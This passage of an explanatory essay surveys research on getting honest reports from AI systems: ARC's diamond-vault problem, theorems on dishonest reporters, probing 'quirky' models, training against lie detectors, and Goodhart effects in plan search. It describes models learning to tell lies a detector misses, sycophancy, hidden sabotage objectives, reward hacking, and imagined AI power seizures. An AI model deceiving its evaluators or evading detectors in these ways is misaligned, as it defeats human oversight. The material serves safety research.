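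This definition requires only a best guess, so an AI that thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the diamond is gone can say it is still there and count as honest. Christiano's IntendedAnswer would include the 45 per cent chance, which is far more useful to the owner when a plan puts lives at risk. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers partly because current language models usually state facts without probabilities.

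### Feedback that rewards honest answers

Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision the referee makes, and he gets one point for each correct call. If he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a player is offside, calling offside earns him 0.7 points on average and letting play continue earns 0.3. He does best by announcing what he believes, even though he'll sometimes be wrong.

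Random mistakes by the reviewer need not change this. If the reviewer is wrong in a random 10 per cent of cases, the honest call earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 points and the dishonest one earns 0.34.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that an AI's honest answers are all true if it is capable enough and has enough information. Enough information here means that the AI's observations settle the answer with certainty. Let δ be the AI's average shortfall in reward, compared with a perfect agent, in the circumstances where that shortfall is largest. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors, implies that the errors in the AI's probabilities shrink in proportion to δ. So when δ is small, the AI assigns the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is less than a half, the AI assigns the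 true answer a higher probability than any other.

Greater capability makes the AI's beliefs more accurate, but whether the AI reports those beliefs depends on how the evaluator's mistakes arise.

### Two agents with the same perfect score

In the earlier vault example, the AI thought the diamond was probably a replica but expected the footage to show a diamond 98 per cent of the time. If the owner marks "it is there" as correct whenever a diamond appears, the AI earns an average of 0.98 points for that answer and 0.02 for the honest answer, "it is not there".

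Friedl and colleagues call mistakes like the owner's learnable, meaning that, given what the AI observes, its best prediction of the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. When such mistakes occur in training, only a dishonest agent can earn the highest reward, so the first theorem rules out an agent that is both honest and robustly capable.

Developers could try to avoid this by training the AI only on cases they can judge perfectly. The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It compares two ways of giving rewards:

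- U gives one point if the answer is the most probable value of Y.
- Ũ gives one point if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. In training, the evaluator's verdict is always the most probable value, so exactly the same answers earn the most under U and Ũ.
2. In some circumstances outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and U and Ũ reward different answers.
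3. An agent that always does as well as possible under Ũ therefore has a perfect record in training but answers dishonestly in those circumstances.
4. A training strategy that might produce any agent with a perfect record might produce this one.

The dishonest agent is like a human simulator, but the evaluator it imitates could also be a machine. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty. An AI trained on perfect labels might learn to recognise correct code, or code that the engineer would call correct. These two kinds of code differ only when a program has faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

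The proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world using the same variables, that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the last of these is too optimistic. The first theorem covers almost all environments in which the AI makes one decision for one reward, the best decision depends on the circumstances, and the decision affects the reward only directly, not through other variables. This last condition may not hold for the vault, because the owner uses the answers to choose a plan, and that plan can affect what the evaluator later sees.

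The theorems still apply to the narrow target, because the framework contains only clear questions. Honesty can therefore fail on clear questions even when the world models match.

The second theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It doesn't cover the methods ARC was already looking for, which would favour the direct translator based on something other than its answers.

The first theorem better supports Soares's pessimism. A weak AI may be unable to predict its evaluator's mistakes, so they affect it much as random errors would. A stronger AI can learn to predict them and get more reward by repeating them. The same feedback could therefore produce an honest weak AI and a dishonest strong one, even without a sharp left turn.

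### Beliefs among other representations

The second theorem may not apply to developers who look inside an AI. But they have to know what to look for, because an AI that models the world represents many things it doesn't believe.

The predictor in the vault might model what the thief thinks, what a guard thinks, and what another very capable AI would conclude from the same sensors. Suppose each of these views includes an answer to "is the diamond safe?" The guard is nearly always right in the cases that people can label, so training could produce a reporter that gives the guard's answer instead of the predictor's own. Its answers would be correct until a thief fooled the guard.

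The predictor might also consist of specialised parts that reach different conclusions. Someone could often learn the US Senate's position by asking the senator with the deciding vote, but this stops working when the majority changes. A reporter that learned to read a single part of the predictor could fail in the same way.

Some of the predictor's beliefs may not be represented explicitly anywhere in the network, so a reporter might have to infer them from context. A reporter could also guess and still give plausible answers, like a student who writes a book report after skipping several chapters. People can usually tell when a student is bluffing about a novel, but they have no comparable test for a network they don't understand.

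ARC's working criteria for knowledge help rule out the guard's view, because it stops tracking the fact when someone fools him. But developers can check this only in cases where they know he is wrong. It would be much harder to rule out the view of an imaginary observer who is wrong only when every person is wrong too.

The confusion is also sometimes harmless. If the imaginary observer is another AI that detects every replica the predictor detects, a reporter that reports the observer's view will still give the owner the right answer. The owner is in danger only if the reporter follows an observer who can be wrong about something the predictor knows.

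### Reading answers that a model does not give

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of some of these ideas. The team trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he says that 23 + 14 = 47 is true. The team trained eight existing models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

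They then trained probes, simple formulas that combine the activity in one layer of a network into a single score. The probes learned to separate true from false answers using only Alice's prompts, and were then tested on Bob's. A probe trained this way could have learned to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same for Alice, much as the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can label.

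In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so that guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's each probe had closed:

share of gap recovered = (probe's score − Bob's score) ÷ (Alice's score − Bob's score)

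The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between Bob's and Alice's scores. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between Bob's average score of 0.53 and Alice's of 0.87, which gives a score of about 0.79. The result varied a good deal between subjects, and the same method recovered only 40 per cent on science questions.

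This harder test is the relevant one for questions people can't check, because developers would also have to train a reporter on easy cases and use it on hard ones. The result is encouraging, since the probes usually didn't learn to copy Bob. But the researchers knew the answers to even the hardest questions. Nobody had trained the models to defeat the probes, and Bob's mistakes followed fairly simple rules that the models learned through light retraining. An AI whose concepts had changed in the way Soares fears would be a much harder test.

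Methods that need no correct labels would be especially useful where people can't supply any. Mallen and colleagues tried two, both of which search for internal patterns that are opposite for a statement and its negation. Trained on all the questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, these methods recovered only 15 and 36 per cent of the gap. The researchers had more success with a detector that learned the network's normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Such a warning could give an owner reason to distrust an answer, but it wouldn't reveal the right one.

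Later experiments used models that withhold a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give clues about a word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The team recovered the word both from the model's text and from its internal activity.

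In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use information that they denied having. One model, for example, adapted its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender. The researchers gave an AI auditor various tools for guessing the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques used only the model's text. This is good news for auditors, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can find knowledge that never affects what a model writes.

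*MechELK* (2026) presents a method for telling knowledge from other representations. The method first locates features in a network that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, then intervenes on them to separate real knowledge from accidental correlations. Finally, it adjusts the network's activity to bring out the answer without retraining the model. It found latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases in which the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. Intervening is a better test than correlation alone, but it would not necessarily rule out the guard's view in the vault example, because a predictor uses what the guard thinks to forecast what he will do.

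### Teaching a model to be candid

Another approach is to train the model to volunteer what it knows. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them when questioned. Afterwards the models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives they had pursued in sabotage tasks, even when prompted to keep quiet.

Developers can easily check a factual error, but they can't normally check whether a model has a hidden objective. The honesty therefore carried over from questions that are easy to check to one that matters more. The researchers could tell that the confessions were accurate because they knew the hidden objectives. A model can also confess only an objective it can describe, whereas ARC wants to recover facts that affect an AI's forecasts even if the AI can't describe them.

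*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives the model a second persona whose job is to report what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, so no separate decoder has to interpret them. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. If that holds as models improve, it favours Christiano's picture of a reporter that grows with the AI over Soares's picture of a scientist with outdated scanning methods.

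*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes that feedback will contain systematic mistakes and gives the model information about them. Each training example includes a description of whoever is judging the answer. When people later use the model, they describe a better judge than any in the training examples.

One test used sums of one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user. In training, s measured how easily the judge was swayed and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer earned more points than correcting it whenever s was above 1. The researchers then told the model that its judge could not be swayed at all, a description it had never seen.

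| Training | Wrong answers the model accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs for each method. With correct descriptions, six runs worked well and three produced models about as sycophantic as the original. The training range also included judges who already rewarded honesty more than sycophancy, so the model didn't have to generalize far beyond its training data.

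In a second test, models were trained on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. The original model, not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82 per cent, so labelling undid only part of the damage.

The method might eventually help with questions people can't check, since developers could describe a judge who knows everything the AI knows. But neither test used such questions. A model might also imitate what people imagine the judge would say, and so become a more sophisticated human simulator.

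### Training against a lie detector

If a detector works, developers will be tempted to use it in training, by rewarding answers it accepts and penalising those it flags. The model might become honest, or it might learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens.

They assembled about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

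Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on correct labels for 5 per cent of the examples. They then simulated raters who prefer lies unless the detector exposes them. The model received 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a detected lie.

| Training method | Lies in the data that the detector caught | Trained model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
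| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their scores. With DPO, it learns from a fixed set of paired replies, so it has less opportunity to discover what gets past the detector. When the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25 per cent of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

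The points show that the GRPO models had adapted to the detector. If a detector catches a share c of ordinary lies, such a lie earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c points on average, which is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if c is below one third. Against the detector that caught 57 per cent, an ordinary lie would have earned about 0.3 points. Lying earned more than telling the truth because the model had learned to tell lies that this detector missed.

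Honesty also depended on how strongly training kept the model close to an honest starting point. GRPO penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, and developers choose the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of replies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. Some of the honesty in these experiments therefore came from the starting models, which were already honest.

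Models trained against the detector stayed honest under some conditions but not others. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty, and a separate detector that plays no part in training. They found no clear trend with size across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors are more accurate on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Developers of advanced reasoning models also tend to use weaker penalties.

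The experiment was also narrower than a test of ARC's reporter. The detector measured how the original model's network responded to each reply, not what happened inside the newly trained model. The experiment therefore tested whether a model would learn to write lies that look honest, but not whether training would change how the model represents the truth.

Every lie in the data contradicts facts in the prompt, so Cundy and Gleave could count how many the detector caught. On questions that people can't check, developers would have no list of known lies, so they could not tell whether their detector caught 95 per cent of lies or 57 per cent.

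## Harmful plans that pass every clear question

Even if researchers overcome these difficulties and build a perfect narrow reporter, the owner of a powerful AI still has to decide which questions to ask and how to use the answers. The planner may be comparing billions of plans. If a few of them are harmful in ways the owner's questions don't cover, the planner could rank one of those highest.

### The factory in Tanzania

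Christiano and colleagues describe a situation they think nobody should accept. AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people understand it so poorly that they can't tell whether it is making tiny drones that would try to kill everyone and rewrite the world's datacentres to record the highest possible reward for the AIs. People would have to trust the factory anyway or enter an endless arms race with their own machines.

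With a perfect narrow reporter, the owner could detect the danger from this factory by asking whether anything made there will kill anyone. If the predictor foresees the attack, the reporter has to answer yes, however the drones work. This question is better than "Is it making weapons?", because people may disagree about whether a device that can kill but also has an ordinary use counts as a weapon.

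One question about an outcome covers every cause of that outcome, which makes such questions much more useful than a list of forbidden methods. A harmful factory gets through only if its harm escapes all the outcome questions that the owner asks. Here are four invented ways that could happen:

| What the factory does | Why the plan passes | What the owner could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a by-product that will leave today's children unable to have children | The owner asked about deaths and illness over the next ten years | How many babies will be born in each of the next fifty years? |
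| Becomes the only supplier of a part that every hospital needs | Everyone stays alive and well | Could people close the factory in ten years without anyone dying? |
| Carries a 0.1% risk of starting an epidemic | The owner accepts any plan with a risk below 1% | What is the total risk from all the plans approved so far? |
| Runs on computer programs that may be able to suffer | Nobody knows whether they can, or whether the question has a clear answer | Perhaps nothing, until people understand such programs better |

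Clear questions would expose the first three harms, but the owner didn't ask them. In the third case, the owner might approve a thousand such factories. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent risk of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 63 per cent. If taking risks saves money, the most profitable plans will tend to have risks just under whatever limit the owner sets.

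The fourth harm may have no clear question at all. (Plans that work by changing people's minds, and plans whose harm the predictor doesn't foresee, also pass, for different reasons.)

A narrow reporter may attribute the fall in births to chance if people couldn't understand the cause, but it has to report the fall itself to anyone who asks.

### Filtering plans and scoring them

An owner can use honest answers as a filter or as a goal. With a filter, the planner looks for the plan that does best at some other task, such as making money, and the owner rejects any plan with an unacceptable answer. With a goal, the owner turns the answers themselves into a score, and the planner looks for the plan that scores highest. If F(a) is how well plan a does at the other task, and Q₁(a) to Qₖ(a) are the answers about it, the two rules are

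- filter: the plan a with the highest F(a), among plans for which every Qᵢ(a) is acceptable
- goal: the plan a with the highest G(Q₁(a), …, Qₖ(a))

The vault's owner filters plans by rejecting every one that loses the diamond. ARC ultimately wants something closer to a goal, a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. It illustrates this with Cakey, an AI that bakes cakes and learns from scores for how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes full marks forever.

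ARC would try to extract the knowledge that Cakey would have gained, without training Cakey. An honest reporter would translate that knowledge into familiar terms, such as whether people are alive, and a person with AI assistants would use it to score predicted futures, following something like the delegation scheme. A new AI would then learn to maximise these scores. ARC calls these ideas rough but believes the person would need only mundane and unambiguous facts.

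Whether a question is used as a filter or a goal matters even when every answer is true. Suppose the owner asks how many people will be alive and fed. If the owner uses this as a filter and accepts any plan where the number is at least as high as today, the planner has no reason to go further once a plan passes. But if the planner's goal is to maximize the number, the highest-scoring plan might crowd the planet with people in the smallest rooms that could sustain them. Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation, meaning that the highest-scoring way to satisfy a description is often an extreme case that the people who wrote it never had in mind.

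The owner could add the size of the rooms to the score, but the planner would then skimp on something else. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a formal version of this argument by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI makes the best possible use of resources. The AI could raise its score by moving land and energy from things that don't count towards it to things that do.

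A filter avoids this pressure on the answers, but the planner still optimises for F. A filter won't protect forests if clearing them makes money and nobody asks about them. Filters can also become goals in practice. Under ARC's delegation scheme, an owner who picks a favourite from a huge number of possible future selves is maximising over the answers, not just rejecting bad candidates.

ARC says its work on eliciting knowledge doesn't involve "searching for milder forms of optimization or thinking about Goodharting". That is a reasonable division of labour for research on honesty, but the sufficiency argument depends on what a planner does with honest answers, so it needs that research too.

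### Four ways for a measure to fail

"Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, writing G for the goal and M for the measure used in its place.

In the regressional case, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. This happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If G and the noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a plan that scores 4 on M is worth only 2 on average, though that is still better than a typical plan.

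In the extremal case, selection reaches conditions in which the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage. *Embedded Agency* calls this type especially frightening because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. People choose their questions about factories based on experience with ordinary ones, where healthy workers, clean air and no accidents usually mean that all is well. They have no such experience with a factory that only an AI could design.

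In the causal case, someone changes the measure without improving the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. A perfect reporter prevents the crudest version, because feeding the camera a false picture doesn't change the reporter's answer about the diamond. But an owner who treats empty hospital beds as a sign of good health can still get a plan that turns patients away, and the reporter's answer that the beds are empty would be true.

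In the adversarial case, another agent has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Someone who knows the owner's questions might likewise design a plan to pass them.

Armstrong's "siren worlds" are the extreme version. He imagines an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who decide whether to bring them about. It designs a world that is irresistible to anyone who inspects it and hides as much misery as possible in the parts they don't understand. Armstrong then argues that the evil AI isn't necessary, because if such worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures will come across them anyway. He also describes "marketing worlds", which rank highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspector, though they hide no deliberate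 evil.

A perfect narrow reporter would expose most siren worlds, since "is anyone here in agony?" is usually a clear question. It wouldn't expose a world whose faults the questions don't cover. Even if such worlds exist, one of them won't necessarily be chosen, because there may be far more good worlds that pass, and some may score just as highly.

### One harmful plan in a million

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a rare option can win. An AI can produce three outputs, and the reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent a spurious feature:

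| Output | How often the AI produces it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Of the two common outputs, the one with the higher reward also has the better result, so the measure looks useful. An AI that produced outputs at the usual rates would average 0.74 in acceptability, but one that always chose the highest reward would produce the third output every time, with an acceptability of 0.4.

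The same calculation works for a planner that compares a huge number of plans. As an illustration, suppose only one in a million of the plans that pass a filter is harmful. The planner draws n passing plans at random and picks the one that scores highest on some other measure, such as profit. The scores of harmless plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0, 1).

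Let p be the share of passing plans that are harmful. If F₀ and F₁ give the chance that a harmless and a harmful plan score below x, and f₁ is the density of harmful scores, then

chance that the winner is harmful = n p ∫ f₁(x) [(1 − p)F₀(x) + pF₁(x)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Each harmful plan wins only if all the others score lower, and the integral adds up the chances over every score it might have. The result depends on how the scores of harmful plans are distributed:

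| Plans compared | Harmful scores N(0, 2²) | Harmful scores N(1, 1) | Harmful scores N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.0055% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁶ | 0.8% | 0.008% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁹ | 69% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10¹² | Nearly 100% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |

In the last column, harm has no effect on the score, so the highest-scoring plan out of a trillion is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

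In the first column, harmful plans score no better on average than harmless ones, but their scores vary twice as much. Among a billion passing plans, the best harmless one typically scores about 6.1. A harmful plan beats that if it scores about three of its own standard deviations above average, as roughly one in 900 does. The billion plans include about a thousand harmful ones, so at least one of them will probably beat the best harmless plan.

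In the middle column, every harmful plan gets a bonus of one point. This raises their average score, but the danger grows much more slowly. The result of a strong search depends on the very best plans of each kind, so a small difference in the spread of scores eventually matters more than a difference in averages. If harmful plans instead lose one point, search makes the owner safer. With a million plans, the chance that a harmful one wins falls to about one in 200 million.

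The danger therefore depends on whether undetected harm pays, and in particular on whether it makes the very highest scores easier to reach.

### Does undetected harm pay?

Some harm clearly makes a plan more profitable. A factory that dumps its waste saves the cost of treating it, and one that ignores a small risk of disaster saves the cost of precautions. Owners learned to ask about waste long ago, but a new industry may cause harms that nobody has identified, and a planner that can shift those harms onto others will score higher. Plans that use unfamiliar methods may also be more likely both to make extraordinary profits and to do damage that nobody thinks to ask about.

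Other harm is useless to a planner. For example, making people sterile doesn't normally help a factory produce more. Causing harm on purpose uses resources, so unless someone gains from the harm, an otherwise identical plan without it will do better. Arguments like this can't settle the question for every task, because the answer depends on what F rewards.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a general version of the problem. They wrote the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error, and asked what happens to V as people select for higher U. The result depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large values are much more common than under a bell curve.

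In one model, someone accepts only results whose score is at least t. If the value and the error are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, then as t grows, the average value of the accepted results falls back to what it would be without selection, because a huge score nearly always results from a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit.

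Developers often try to control the error with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence, like the one in the lie-detector experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, if a model gives a reply worth a million points once in every 100,000 replies and otherwise behaves normally, its average reward rises by ten points. With larger and rarer rewards, the average can be arbitrarily high while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

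"Catastrophic" here means only that the owner gains nothing from optimisation. If nearly all passing plans are harmless, a planner that does no better than chance is usually safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this weak form of Goodhart's law from a strong form, in which further optimisation does damage. They find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

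Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's replies. The larger reward model's scores looked light-tailed on replies from an ordinary chatbot. The team also searched directly for text with unusually high scores, but found none extreme enough to produce the failure. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of its replies would raise its average reward by only about 0.03, while greatly increasing its KL divergence.

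This is good news about those reward models, but light tails alone don't make strong search safe. Every distribution in the table above is a bell curve, which has light tails, and harmful plans still take over in the first column. The favourable theorems don't apply there because they require error and value to be independent, and the two are linked in the illustration, where harmful plans have more variable scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models also seem to break this condition. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't require independence.

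Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) ran the closest experiment to the case of a filter followed by a search, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They studied a common arrangement in which a language model writes N replies, a safety model rejects those that look unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They call it "safety hacking" when the reply picked is an unsafe one that got past the safety model. Their filter makes mistakes, which a perfect reporter wouldn't, but if the list of questions put to the reporter is incomplete, a few harmful plans still end up among those the owner allows.

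They first ran a simulation in which 39 per cent of candidate replies were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60 per cent. The safe candidates had a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as variable for the unsafe ones. The chosen reply was unsafe 2.3 per cent of the time with one candidate and 99.96 per cent of the time with 8,192. Choosing at random among the replies that passed caused no such increase, so the increase came from ranking replies by the reward model's scores.

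Wachi and colleagues then used real language models. They took 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, generated 256 replies to each, and filtered them with a safety model called Llama Guard. They used a separate classifier to determine which replies were really unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe choices with 1 reply | Unsafe choices with 256 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
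| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The replies, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both rows. With Beaver, the best unsafe reply beat the best safe one more often as the number of replies grew. With Skywork, this happened less often, and more search made the choice safer. This is direct evidence that, with the same imperfect filter, more search can make the choice safer or less safe, depending on what the search rewards.

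The changes were also far smaller than in the simulation. But searching through 256 replies is very mild compared with searching through a billion plans, and Skywork's good result at 256 might not hold in larger searches. Wachi and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, an unsafe choice becomes almost certain if unsafe candidates have the heavier upper tail of scores, however rare they are. Their theory covers only candidates drawn independently. A planner that uses what it learns from each attempt to steer the next towards higher scores might make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

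### Asking more questions

One reply is to treat unclear answers as failures. This could stop the factory whose programs may suffer, if someone asks about the programs. But it can't stop the factory that has become too important to close, because the owner got a clear and reassuring answer to every question they asked about it.

A broader reply is to ask more questions. Christiano and colleagues would push techniques such as debate between AIs as far as possible to improve people's understanding. Such AIs could also suggest questions about a plan, for example by looking for effects that ordinary factories don't have.

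Better questions can help a great deal. In the first column of the illustration, suppose they remove all but one in a thousand of the harmful plans that used to pass, leaving one in a billion. The chance of a harmful winner among a billion plans falls from 69 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Among a trillion plans, it falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 18 per cent, so the problem returns as the search grows. These figures assume that the remaining harmful plans score no higher than the ones removed.

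That assumption may be wrong, since the harm that is hardest to think of may also be the most profitable. ARC suggests training several different reporters and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering, but it warns that this stops working once training rewards a reporter for raising alarms. The same applies to assistants that suggest questions. If an assistant is rewarded for every worry it raises, it will raise one about every plan, and the owner will have to ignore some of those worries.

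Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about adding prohibitions one at a time. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, he imagines people who tell an AI to make everyone happy and then forbid it to give them heroin. The AI's next-best plan is likely to be another drug with much the same effect that the prohibition doesn't cover. People forbid that one too, and the process repeats whenever the AI becomes able to consider more plans. He expects this under three conditions:

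- The AI searches for anything that achieves its goal, so blocking one plan leaves others that achieve it in a similar way.
- The situation is too complicated for people to describe every similar plan. In noughts and crosses, someone could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square works the same way.
- The AI's goal doesn't fully capture what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless corrections of this kind, because checkmate defines exactly what counts as winning.

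*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar cycle in the training of current models. A model exploits a flaw in the system that evaluates it, people fix the flaw, and further training responds to the fix. The paper adds that selection can make an error common even if the original model rarely made it. But it notes that a simplified score doesn't have to cause trouble, since for some tasks a single number ranks every result correctly.

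A perfect narrow reporter weakens the second of Yudkowsky's conditions. He points out that "poisonous" is a single word for a very complicated set of molecules, which no list of forbidden chemicals will capture. With an honest reporter, the owner can ask "Will anyone be poisoned?" instead of relying on a list. The reporter answers from the predictor's knowledge of what substances do to the body, so the question covers substances that nobody has invented yet, and the planner can't get around it by changing one atom in a molecule.

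The third condition remains, because an honest reporter doesn't tell the owner everything that matters. An owner who has asked about poison, hunger, injury and imprisonment may still have left out something equally important. The main uncertainty in this reply is how quickly the owner can eliminate such omissions. If nearly everything people care about affects a few dozen outcomes they can already name, a careful list could cover most of it. But if people keep discovering new things that matter, as they did with the ozone layer, a list written today will have gaps that a strong planner can exploit.

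Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should search for plans only within a set of approved strategies, rather than consider every conceivable plan except the forbidden ones.

### Limiting the search

The simplest way to limit a search is to stop at the first plan that passes. In the illustration, this would keep the chance of harm at one in a million, but the plan would have only an average score. As a compromise, Armstrong suggests having people choose among the futures that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. He thinks the resulting set of about 33.5 million futures is too small to include a siren world by accident, as long as no decision involves switching on another AI that is trying to impress the inspector.

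Taylor proposed a more precise compromise, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, explains how it chooses:

1. Start with a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be under some ordinary way of acting, for example if a person were choosing.
2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to do at the task.
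3. Take the top fraction q, measured by the base distribution, and choose at random within it according to the base probabilities.

With q = 0.1, the AI picks from the best tenth of the actions that the base distribution would produce. It never has to know which actions are harmful. Let B(a) be the base probability of action a, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so

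expected cost = Σ Pr(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [B(a) ÷ q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under B

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the most harmful actions are the ones that score highest. MIRI reports that Taylor proved no other strategy with the same guarantee does better at the task.

The table below applies this to the illustration. The passing plans are the base distribution, and the scores of harmful plans are spread twice as widely. The third column gives the actual chance of harm in that case.

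| q | Chance of harm, at most | Chance of harm in the illustration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.0003% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.006% | 3.4 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 0.9% | 4.9 |

A tighter bound on risk lowers the average score, as the last column shows. With q = 0.001, the owner can be sure the risk is at most 0.1 per cent, but the average score is 3.4, compared with about 6.1 for the best harmless plan among a billion. To get a score near 5, the owner has to accept a value of q at which the bound guarantees nothing.

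Whether the lower score is acceptable depends on the task and on the competition. For a factory that makes medicines, a score of 3.4 may be more than enough. But the fourth premise of the sufficiency argument is that an aligned AI can gather resources about as well as an unaligned one. If a rival searches a billion plans and takes the best without regard for harm, an owner who limits the search may lose to it. Limiting the search would then avoid one danger but make the fourth premise less likely to hold.

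The bound also covers only a single choice. In the illustration, an AI that makes a thousand independent choices with q = 0.001 would have about a 6 per cent chance of making at least one harmful choice. The risk is worse when one action prepares for the next. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the AI quantilizes each separately with q = 0.1, the disaster could become as much as 10¹⁰ times more likely than under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this multiplication, but then the AI can't rethink the plan as events unfold.

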